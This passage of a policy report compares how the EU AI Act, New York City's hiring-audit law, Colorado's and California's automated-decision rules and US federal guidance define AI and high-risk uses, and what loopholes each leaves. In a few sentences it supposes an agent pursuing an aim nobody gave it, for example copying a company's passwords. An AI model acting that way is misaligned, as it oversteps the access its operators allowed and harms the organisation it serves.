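No authority has to approve this decision in advance. The provider documents its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and shows the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

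The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent several kinds of relabelling. A provider could not make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to be involved, a tactic that Yew and colleagues predicted. It also could not split a high-risk system into modules that each look harmless, because authorities would assess the combination, including agents that work together. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" would not count as performing a narrow procedural task, because deciding which documents are useful is already part of judging the case. In the chapter on general principles, the Commission adds that a provider can't rely on terms of service that forbid high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them.

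Lenders can rarely use the Article 6(3) filter for credit scorecards. It is never available for a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation, as a personal credit scorecard does. A lender that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has a strong reason to argue that its scorecard isn't AI. That argument also leaves less of a record, because a provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to register its system, while one that decides its software isn't AI does not.

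Lenders can avoid the credit-scoring category in a few other ways. The European Commission treats a system that assesses only companies as outside it, even when a company's owner personally backs the loan. Its draft goes further and also leaves out systems that assess small businesses that are not separate legal entities, if those systems use only business data. But the draft also classes sole traders as natural persons, and their business and personal finances are often hard to separate.

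According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements are typically outside the category too, unless the bank also intends to use them to assess borrowers. But the same model is often used for both, because EU banking rules expect a bank that uses its own ratings for capital purposes to rely on them when approving loans as well.

The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

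### How companies classify their systems

The best-known early evidence is from 2023, before the Act was final, when the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies used in areas such as human resources, customer service and production. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had predicted 5 to 15%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because lawmakers later changed both the list of uses and the exemptions.

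In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observed how 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI projects with an online questionnaire. In the first round, eleven people worked through their own projects while researchers watched. These participants often struggled to tell whether a project met the definition of an AI system. Of the ten the researchers later asked, only half agreed that they had felt confident using the questionnaire on their own.

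The other 67 worked unobserved, and 21 of them found particular questions difficult. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside body to certify their system. The term "safety component" had also caused trouble in the first round, partly because the Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery law. Some participants misread the questions about prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for.

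Schnitzer and colleagues collected these data before the Commission issued its guidelines on the definition, so some of the confusion may have eased. They measured confidence and difficulty more than accuracy, and confident employees can still be wrong. Participants also brought projects they already considered AI. Someone who considered a scorecard just statistics would probably not have volunteered it, so neither study can show how many systems companies have kept out of the Act by calling them something else.

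### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the definition of an AI system and the four conditions of Article 6(3) unchanged, so it did not settle the question about logistic regression.

Lawmakers did narrow "safety component", one of the terms that had confused participants in the questionnaire study. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore can't avoid this classification by describing a car's braking software as a convenience. Lawmakers also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery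 law.

A new Annex XIV lists types of AI for the bodies that will certify high-risk systems. It includes systems based on "search and optimisation", which is in some tension with the Commission's exclusion of the chess program. It also lists agentic AI under "emerging AI technologies". The list suggests that lawmakers still had a fairly broad idea of AI, though it doesn't change the definition.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers relying on Article 6(3) should no longer have to register their systems. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two items from the entry: the list of countries where the system is available and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The public will still be able to see which of the four conditions a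 provider has relied on, but only authorities can ask for the reasoning.

Most of the high-risk duties now start later.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and first prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
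| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also extends an exemption for existing systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council clarified that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type. A vendor could sell one copy of a scorecard in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged design for years. This gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if the borrowers it scores have changed. It is less clear whether a lender could re-estimate the weights each year and keep the exemption.

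According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer group BEUC thought the political deal behind these changes weakened key protections, while the technology lobbies CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper cuts. As of December 2026, the main high-risk duties have not begun to apply, so there is no enforcement record showing how authorities will treat a disputed classification.

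### Sorting the five test systems

| System | An AI system under Article 3(1)? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | No, basic data processing | No |
| B: credit scorecard | Disputed | Yes, if it is AI and scores individuals |
| C: rules-based payments agent | Probably not | No, payments are not a listed use |
| D: distilled agent | Yes | Depends on its intended purpose |
| E: in-house frontier model | Yes, as part of a working system | Probably not |

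The spreadsheet is the easiest to classify, because the Commission names ordinary spreadsheet software among its exclusions.

The scorecard's status may depend on whether an algorithm or a person chose the bands. If an algorithm did, the scorecard is probably AI, and a new one will be high-risk from December 2027. If a person did, the lender can argue that it is ordinary statistics. The scorecard would count as a model under the American, British and Canadian definitions in either case.

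The payments agent falls outside the Act's definition because people wrote all its rules. It might fall inside if it worked like an expert system, combining those rules to reach conclusions that nobody had written down. That would make little practical difference, since sending payments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. What software is allowed to do on its own matters much less under the Act than under the OCC's framework.

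The distilled agent is clearly AI, but its duties depend heavily on how its developer describes it. If the developer advertises it for any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would count those uses as part of its intended purpose. If the developer sells it only for organising files, it probably isn't high-risk, even with the same skills and access to a company's computers. Intended purpose is a poor basis for addressing alignment-relevant risk, because an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it is by definition acting outside its intended purpose.

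The in-house frontier model would meet the definition once its developer built it into a working system, but AI research is not a listed use. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research, and most research and development before a system reaches the market. A developer that uses the model only to build its successors could rely on one or both exemptions, though the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

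## Automated-decision laws in New York City, Colorado and California: how much must the machine decide?

Under the EU's AI Act, a lender may be able to avoid the definition of AI by having a person set its scorecard's bands. Several American laws depend less on how a system works than on how much it contributes to a decision about a person, such as whether they get a job or a loan. These laws are difficult to apply because someone has to judge how much a score influenced the person who read it. New York City has enforced a law like this for hiring software since July 2023. Employers there mostly make the judgment themselves, and few have published the audits the law requires.

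### The task force and the spreadsheet

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used for policing, penalties and services. The council dropped that idea in December and created a task force instead, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history of the episode for the AI Now Institute. The task force had 18 months to recommend how the city should oversee its "automated decision systems".

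New York City's law defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that people use to make or help make decisions. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) thought that, read literally, this might cover an employee who types figures into a spreadsheet, adds them with a formula and looks at the total. The task force's members never agreed on a definition. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor named them, their chair told the council that they were still working on one, as City & State New York's *Automated Decision Systems under study* (2019) reports.

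Some members, including Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, wanted to keep the broad wording. Whittaker argued that a system's purpose should decide whether it counts, so a spreadsheet could qualify. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors for a government benefit. Purpose seems like the right test, because a formula that can't do much harm when it totals an office's paper orders could leave someone without a home when it totals their points for a housing benefit.

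The broad definition probably wasn't the only obstacle. The council had also asked the task force for criteria to identify which systems needed oversight, so members could have kept the definition and recommended duties for only a few systems. They did suggest that agencies prioritize systems by factors such as whether they use personal data or machine learning and how much they affect people. But some members complained that the city wouldn't give them a list of the systems it used, and without one it is hard to tell how many systems a definition covers.

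O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, concludes from cases like this that regulators should start with a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms that only complex algorithms cause. In O'Shaughnessy's best example, British officials used decades-old statistical methods to assign school grades in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and the resulting row over bias led senior civil servants to resign.

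### Local Law 144 and the narrower rule

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), passed that November, bars private employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

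The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 44 divided by 52, or about 0.85. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is far below 0.8.

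The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and "is used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It lists spreadsheets among the tools it excludes, but describes those tools as ones that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers a spreadsheet that supports such decisions and materially affects people.

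The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then had to explain "substantially assist or replace". Under its 2023 rule, a tool does this only if the employer uses its output in one of three ways:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

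The word "substantially" could have covered a score that counts for a third of a decision. Under the rule, the score has to outweigh every other criterion. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the interview and references count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally.

A software score can decide the outcome even when it has the same weight as the other criteria. Suppose interviewers and referees give almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the software's scores range from 1 to 10. A candidate with 9 from the software and 7 from both the interviewer and the referee totals 23. That beats a candidate with 4 from the software and 8 from both people, who totals 20, even though both people rated the second candidate higher. An employer could also ask its vendor to split one score into "skills" and "fit", each worth 25%, and count the interview for 30%. Read literally, the rule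 would not cover either score, although together they make up half the decision.

Most employers don't write down how much weight they give each factor. A recruiter looks at a score and a résumé and forms an impression, and the employer can say that the recruiter gave the résumé at least as much weight. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, and the recruiter may not know either. An employer can't escape the law merely by saying that it doesn't rely "solely" on the tool, because a score that outweighs every other factor is still covered. But it can escape by adding that another factor, such as the résumé, counted at least as much as the score.

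The rule also covers only techniques in which a computer chooses at least some of the inputs or their weights in order to make the prediction more accurate. A formula with weights that a manager picked is therefore not covered, no matter how heavily the employer relies on it.

### What 155 students found

Early searches for published audits found very little. That September, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding five companies' results with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors.

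Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched more systematically. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. From late October to early November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and e-mailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

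| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs listed | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers from an earlier search for audits, which had found 14, so the true share among companies of this kind was probably below 5%. However, the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers e-mailed to applicants.

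The figures don't show that 95% of these employers broke the law. If researchers found no audit on an employer's website, the employer might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way the rule doesn't cover. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit deep in its website, or have withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit shows neither a breach nor an exemption. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

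Employers' replies are the most direct evidence about scope. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool. Still, fewer than 7% of the employers replied, and a company with no hiring software would also have said the law didn't apply.

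The researchers recommend covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An auditor could tell from the software whether a system is covered. This definition would also cover scores that recruiters ignore, and it would remove the current rule's useful incentive for employers to rely less on software. But an employer that really ignores a score can avoid the cost of an audit by switching the score off.

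### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline, pretending to have complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

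The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Earlier researchers had identified all 32 companies as having published audits. The difference therefore suggests that the department missed faults in published audits, but it can't show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

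The auditors also found that the department did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help in deciding whether a tool was covered (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This matters more for the definition than the misrouted calls do, because the rule depends on the details of how an employer uses a score, and the department had admitted that it lacked technical expertise.

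The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Since it had received very few complaints and had reviewed only companies with published audits, it had little chance of finding any. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including more interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

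### Was the wording to blame?

Small fines are a poor explanation on their own, because the fines may have been large enough to matter if anyone had been likely to impose them. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Suppose an audit and legal advice cost $30,000. An employer that expected the maximum fine would save money by ignoring the law only if it put the chance of a fine below about 5.5%. With enforcement this weak, many employers could reasonably have put it lower.

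Some employers, especially small ones, may not have known about the law. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the companies in this sample, many of which are large and have legal departments. The researchers told employers about the law by e-mail and found only two more audits as a result.

Fear of lawsuits is a stronger alternative explanation for unpublished audits. An audit with a ratio below 0.8 gives a rejected applicant useful evidence, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse than this, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The law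 covered the tools of the clients who withheld audits, so the narrow rule doesn't explain why they didn't publish. But the rule does protect them, because outsiders can't tell them from companies that the law exempts.

The wording and the weak enforcement probably made each other worse. A complaint-based system depends on applicants recognising violations, but they can't see how much weight a recruiter gave a score. The city's promised improvements concern enforcement, not the definition, so they could help separate the effects of the two. If many more employers publish audits over the next few years, weak enforcement was probably the larger problem. If few do, the case against the wording gets stronger, but only slightly, because the department refuses to look beyond complaints. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

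### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado set a lower threshold than New York City and kept it fairly low when it rewrote its law. The 2024 act covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

Colorado's 2026 replacement law covers technology used to "materially influence" such a decision. To meet that standard, the technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and must affect the outcome.

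The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" narrows the law, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a low score, but the loan officer would have refused the loan anyway because the applicant has no income. The score was capable of altering the outcome, so it would have counted under the 2024 act. Under the new law, the lender can argue that the score made no difference. That argument may fail, because the law lists scoring and ranking among the ways an output can affect a decision.

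Colorado's new law covers a broader range of technology than its 2024 act. The 2024 act applied only to AI, which it defined by a system's ability to infer, much as the EU does. The new law applies to any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for a decision about someone, so a lender can't avoid it by choosing its scorecard's bands by hand. The lender could move the scorecard to a spreadsheet, but the law's exclusion for spreadsheets may not cover one that calculates a score automatically.

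Colorado's law covers a system even if a human reviews its decisions. Someone who gets a bad outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's answer. This is a better use of human review than New York's, where an employer can use a recruiter's involvement to avoid the law.

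Companies could also try to rely on other exclusions. The law leaves out tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, provided they don't produce a score or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that omits an important fact could have that influence, but the company wouldn't know that the law applied unless it noticed the omission. The law also excludes chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid such use. A vendor can easily add the ban to its terms, but an employer that pastes résumés into the chatbot and asks for a ranking probably can't rely on the exclusion, because it intends to use the answer in a hiring decision.

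The legislature let the attorney general resolve some of the uncertainty by issuing rules on "materially influence", with examples, presumptions and objective indicators. A presumption could be very useful. For instance, a rule could presume that a score influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw it first, unless the company proves otherwise.

### Who wanted Colorado's law changed

Technology companies had warned that the 2024 act would drive firms out of the state, while consumer advocates wanted more regulation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation between the two sides. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new bill, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive".

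The federal government also opposed the act, which President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out as excessive. In April 2026 an AI developer sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on the developer's side (Holland & Knight, 2026). The lawsuit, brought by xAI, could still delay the new law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

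The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody knows how companies would have responded to its "substantial factor" test. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law's first year, based on a state estimate that it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee, or about 800 hours a year. The law covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. Existing staff can help, but New York's experience suggests that a regulator with so little time will mostly wait for complaints.

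Colorado will at least collect better records. From January 2028 until the start of 2030, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation.

### California: no human involvement

California's privacy regulator moved much further than Colorado. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* would have covered technology used to execute a decision or to replace or "substantially facilitate" human decision-making. The draft generally excluded calculators and spreadsheets, unless a business used them for one of those purposes. Its example was a company that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. This seems a sensible answer to a question similar to the one New York's task force had spent 18 months on.

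The agency revised the draft in May 2025 after criticism that Faegre Drinker (2025) describe as broad. Governor Gavin Newsom had urged the agency not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final rules cover only technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide "without human involvement".

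The agency did define human involvement fairly strictly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

This rule is easier to check than New York's. An official can't measure how much weight a recruiter gave a score, but can ask for training records and see whether the recruiter was allowed to disagree. It is harder to tell whether the recruiter analysed anything. Suppose software recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reverses five of the recommendations. The software may be very accurate, or the recruiter may be deferring to it. One way to find out is to insert some recommendations that are clearly wrong. A recruiter who approves 18 out of 20 of these is providing little human involvement.

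Even having an honest reviewer puts the system outside the automated-decision rules, however strongly the score influences the decision, and applicants then lose the protection of those rules.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the references to artificial intelligence from its rules. One commenter worried that companies would escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were "actually AI". The agency disagreed, since the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces a human decision. It was probably right, because a company that can avoid the rules by appointing a reviewer has little to gain from renaming its software.

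The next table applies each wording to the same case. A recruiter making a hiring decision gives a software score 30% of the weight, the interview 40% and references 30%.

| Wording | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York City law, 2021 | Arguably | 30% may "substantially assist" |
| New York City rule, 2023 | No | The interview counts for more |
| Colorado, 2024 | Yes, if the tool is AI | The score could alter the outcome |
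| Colorado, 2026 | Yes, in most cases | The score is more than trivial and affects the ranking |
| California draft | Arguably | The score may "substantially facilitate" the decision |
| California final rules | No | The recruiter analyses the score and can overrule it |

From October 2027, Connecticut will cover hiring tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, but it will require notices rather than audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt's account of the Illinois law mentions no minimum level of influence. An employer there would have less reason to understate a tool's role, since a discriminatory result is illegal whether the tool's score counted for 10% or 90% of the decision.

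### Sorting the five test systems

| System | New York City | Colorado, 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | No | No | No |
| B: credit scorecard | No, it isn't for hiring | Yes, if it influences loans | Only without human involvement |
| C: rules-based payments agent | No | Usually not | Possibly, if it decides about people |
| D: distilled agent | Only if it screens workers and its output dominates | Only if it influences a listed decision | Only if it decides about people without human involvement |
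| E: in-house frontier model | No | No | No |

The table assumes that the interest spreadsheet only calculates what a borrower owes. If a lender used a spreadsheet to decide who gets a loan, coverage would depend on whether the spreadsheet needed human analysis in Colorado, and on whether anyone reviewed the result in California.

Colorado's law covers the credit scorecard more clearly than EU law does, because coverage doesn't depend on who chose the bands. The extra work may be modest, since a lender that already sends applicants the notices required by federal credit law can often use them to meet Colorado's disclosure rules too.

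California's law may not cover the payments agent when it pays a supplier's invoice, even though it acts without human approval, because the payment isn't a decision about a person. The agent is more likely to be covered if it decides whose benefits to stop, which would probably count as a consequential decision in Colorado.

Colorado's law would cover the distilled agent while it ranks job applicants, but not while the same company has it reorganise a database. As the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out, these rules apply based on how people use a system rather than how they build it. That makes sense for discrimination but fits alignment-relevant risk poorly, because an agent that copies a company's passwords in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it may not be making a decision about anyone.

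None of these laws covers the in-house frontier model while it does AI research. Colorado's definition of "developer" also generally excludes anyone who develops a system only for research or internal purposes. If the company used the model to rank its own job applicants, it could have duties as an employer. It would then have to tell applicants about the ranking, but not about what else the model was doing.

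## United States federal rules: broad definitions used to list, exempt and rename AI

State and city laws on automated decisions use definitions to impose duties on companies. Congress has not passed a general law on how companies may use AI, so federal officials have used broad definitions for other purposes: to list the government's own systems and, since September 2026, to give the technology a new name. The House of Representatives also tried to use one to shield AI from state laws. A broader definition puts more software on the government's list, but under the House proposal it would also have exempted more software from state laws.

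### The definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)

Congress put its most widely borrowed definition of AI in a January 2021 law on research and coordination. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of "human-defined objectives". The definition's second sentence describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, turning what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and using "model inference" to come up with options.

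It is unclear whether the definition's second sentence narrows the first. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a decision that influences a real environment, when to switch on the heating, for an objective a person defined, so the first sentence covers it. But it builds no model from its readings, so it is excluded if the second sentence adds a condition and included if that sentence only describes typical AI. The EU has a similar problem with "infers", though the European Commission has at least published guidelines on what it thinks the word means.

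The American and European definitions come from different versions of an OECD definition. Congress followed the 2019 version, which refers to "human-defined" objectives. In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined", partly because a system can also learn objectives from data, and the EU's AI Act accordingly covers "implicit" objectives. The American wording probably still covers an agent that has acquired an aim nobody gave it, because the agent can also work towards objectives that people set. But Congress evidently didn't have such agents in mind.

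There has been little reason to argue over whether the definition covers thermostats, because it creates no duties by itself. It applies only within one chapter of federal law, which deals with matters such as a national advisory committee. But other documents can borrow it, as President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI did. A stricter rule that used the definition would also take on its breadth and ambiguity.

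### Listing the government's own AI

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces the practice to a 2020 order from Trump's first term, and Congress later made it a legal requirement. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, writes the instructions.

Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies compile the inventories using the definition in section 238(g) of a 2019 defence law, not the newer one in 9401(3). The older definition is at least as broad, and a system has to fit only one of its five descriptions of AI. According to Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements* (2025), OMB's main memo on AI use adds that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify". When agencies are unsure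 whether to report something, OMB wants them to "err on the side of inclusion".

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, lists 3,611 uses reported by 41 agencies for 2025. At least 1,040 were fully deployed, and many of the rest were still in development or on trial. The total was nearly 70% higher than the year before, but some of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, although FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes its spokeswoman as saying that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started listing research projects it had previously left out. The definition of AI was the same in both years, so a count like this depends as much on the exclusions as on the definition.

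To keep the work manageable, OMB lets agencies report twenty common AI uses collectively, including scheduling meetings, sorting e-mail and drafting documents. This form of tiering seems necessary because so many federal employees have access to chatbots. According to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies have each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

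But two of the twenty uses are less routine than the others: generating code, and managing or implementing security controls for information systems. An autonomous agent that writes software or changes security settings could do a lot of damage if it pursued an aim nobody gave it. Unless the agency decides that the use is high-impact, it can list the agent on the same line of the inventory as a simple code-completion tool.

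### What counts as high-impact

Listing a system in the inventory creates little work for an agency. The main duties come from OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, which requires "minimum risk management practices" for high-impact AI. Agencies must test each high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, get an independent review, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

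The law firm Wiley quotes the government's test for high-impact AI in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. AI meets the test if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person. So the government defines AI very broadly but uses a much narrower test for duties. Like New York City's rule on hiring software, this test requires someone to judge how much a score influenced a human decision.

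Agencies reached very different results.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Some of this variation makes sense, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and decides on benefits, while NASA mostly does research. It is harder to believe that only two of the 447 AI uses at the government's main health department are high-impact.

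The share of riskier uses fell from roughly 16% in 2024, when the Biden administration's categories applied, to 12% in 2025. Without NASA's 425 entries, most of which are for research, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so the narrower test explains at most part of the drop.

### Ruling a use out

M-25-21 presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular one is not. Agencies did this for 110 uses and counted 445 others as high-impact. Some of those 445 may never have been on the list of presumed uses, so agencies ruled out about a fifth (110 of 555) or more of the uses they recorded as presumed high-impact.

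Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Wirtschafter called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler would rather ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision, which is much easier to answer.

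Friedler's test would cover many more systems, including some that hardly matter. Suppose software puts a medical file in date order for an official deciding a disability claim. The software is part of the process, but an appeals procedure for date order would be pointless. The current test, however, leaves out software that matters a lot. If software summarises the same file and misses a diagnosis, the official can still truthfully say that the decision was based on the file, so the test doesn't cover the software.

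Hiring is a good example because private employers in New York City face a similar question. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a memo on AI in federal recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact under the memo. An agency that uses software to sort applicants for a human evaluator may therefore have no high-impact duties for that software.

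FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April deadline. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The labels changed just as the duties began, which makes this some of the best evidence so far of reclassification under any AI rule. It doesn't prove that agencies relabelled systems to avoid work, because a deadline can also lead people to check properly for the first time. NASA says it ruled out three potentially high-impact uses only after a thorough assessment.

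Agencies could also avoid safeguards through waivers, but they rarely did. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Most agencies mention no waivers, and FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. That waiver covered the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department had not classed the tool as high-impact.

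Agencies have an incentive to decide that a system isn't high-impact instead of issuing a waiver. That decision removes all the safeguards at once, and it looks much less embarrassing than a waiver, which usually amounts to a public admission that the agency is running a high-impact system without one of its safeguards.

Outside checks on these decisions are rare. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports one from September 2026, when the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

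### Blank fields, and a Dutch comparison

The inventory contains little information on safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* finds no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, and an established way to appeal for only 16. It rightly treats a blank as "not stated" rather than "no".

Many of the answers may be blank because OMB required them only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. About 29% of all reported uses were deployed. If the same share applied to high-impact uses, agencies would have had to answer for about 128, and they answered the question about testing for 127. The match could be a coincidence, since high-impact uses may be deployed more or less often than others, but it suggests that the blanks are weak evidence of neglect. The answers agencies did give are more worrying. Of the 128 uses with an answer about appeals, 16 had an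 established process, 78 had one in progress, and agencies considered the question inapplicable to the other 34.

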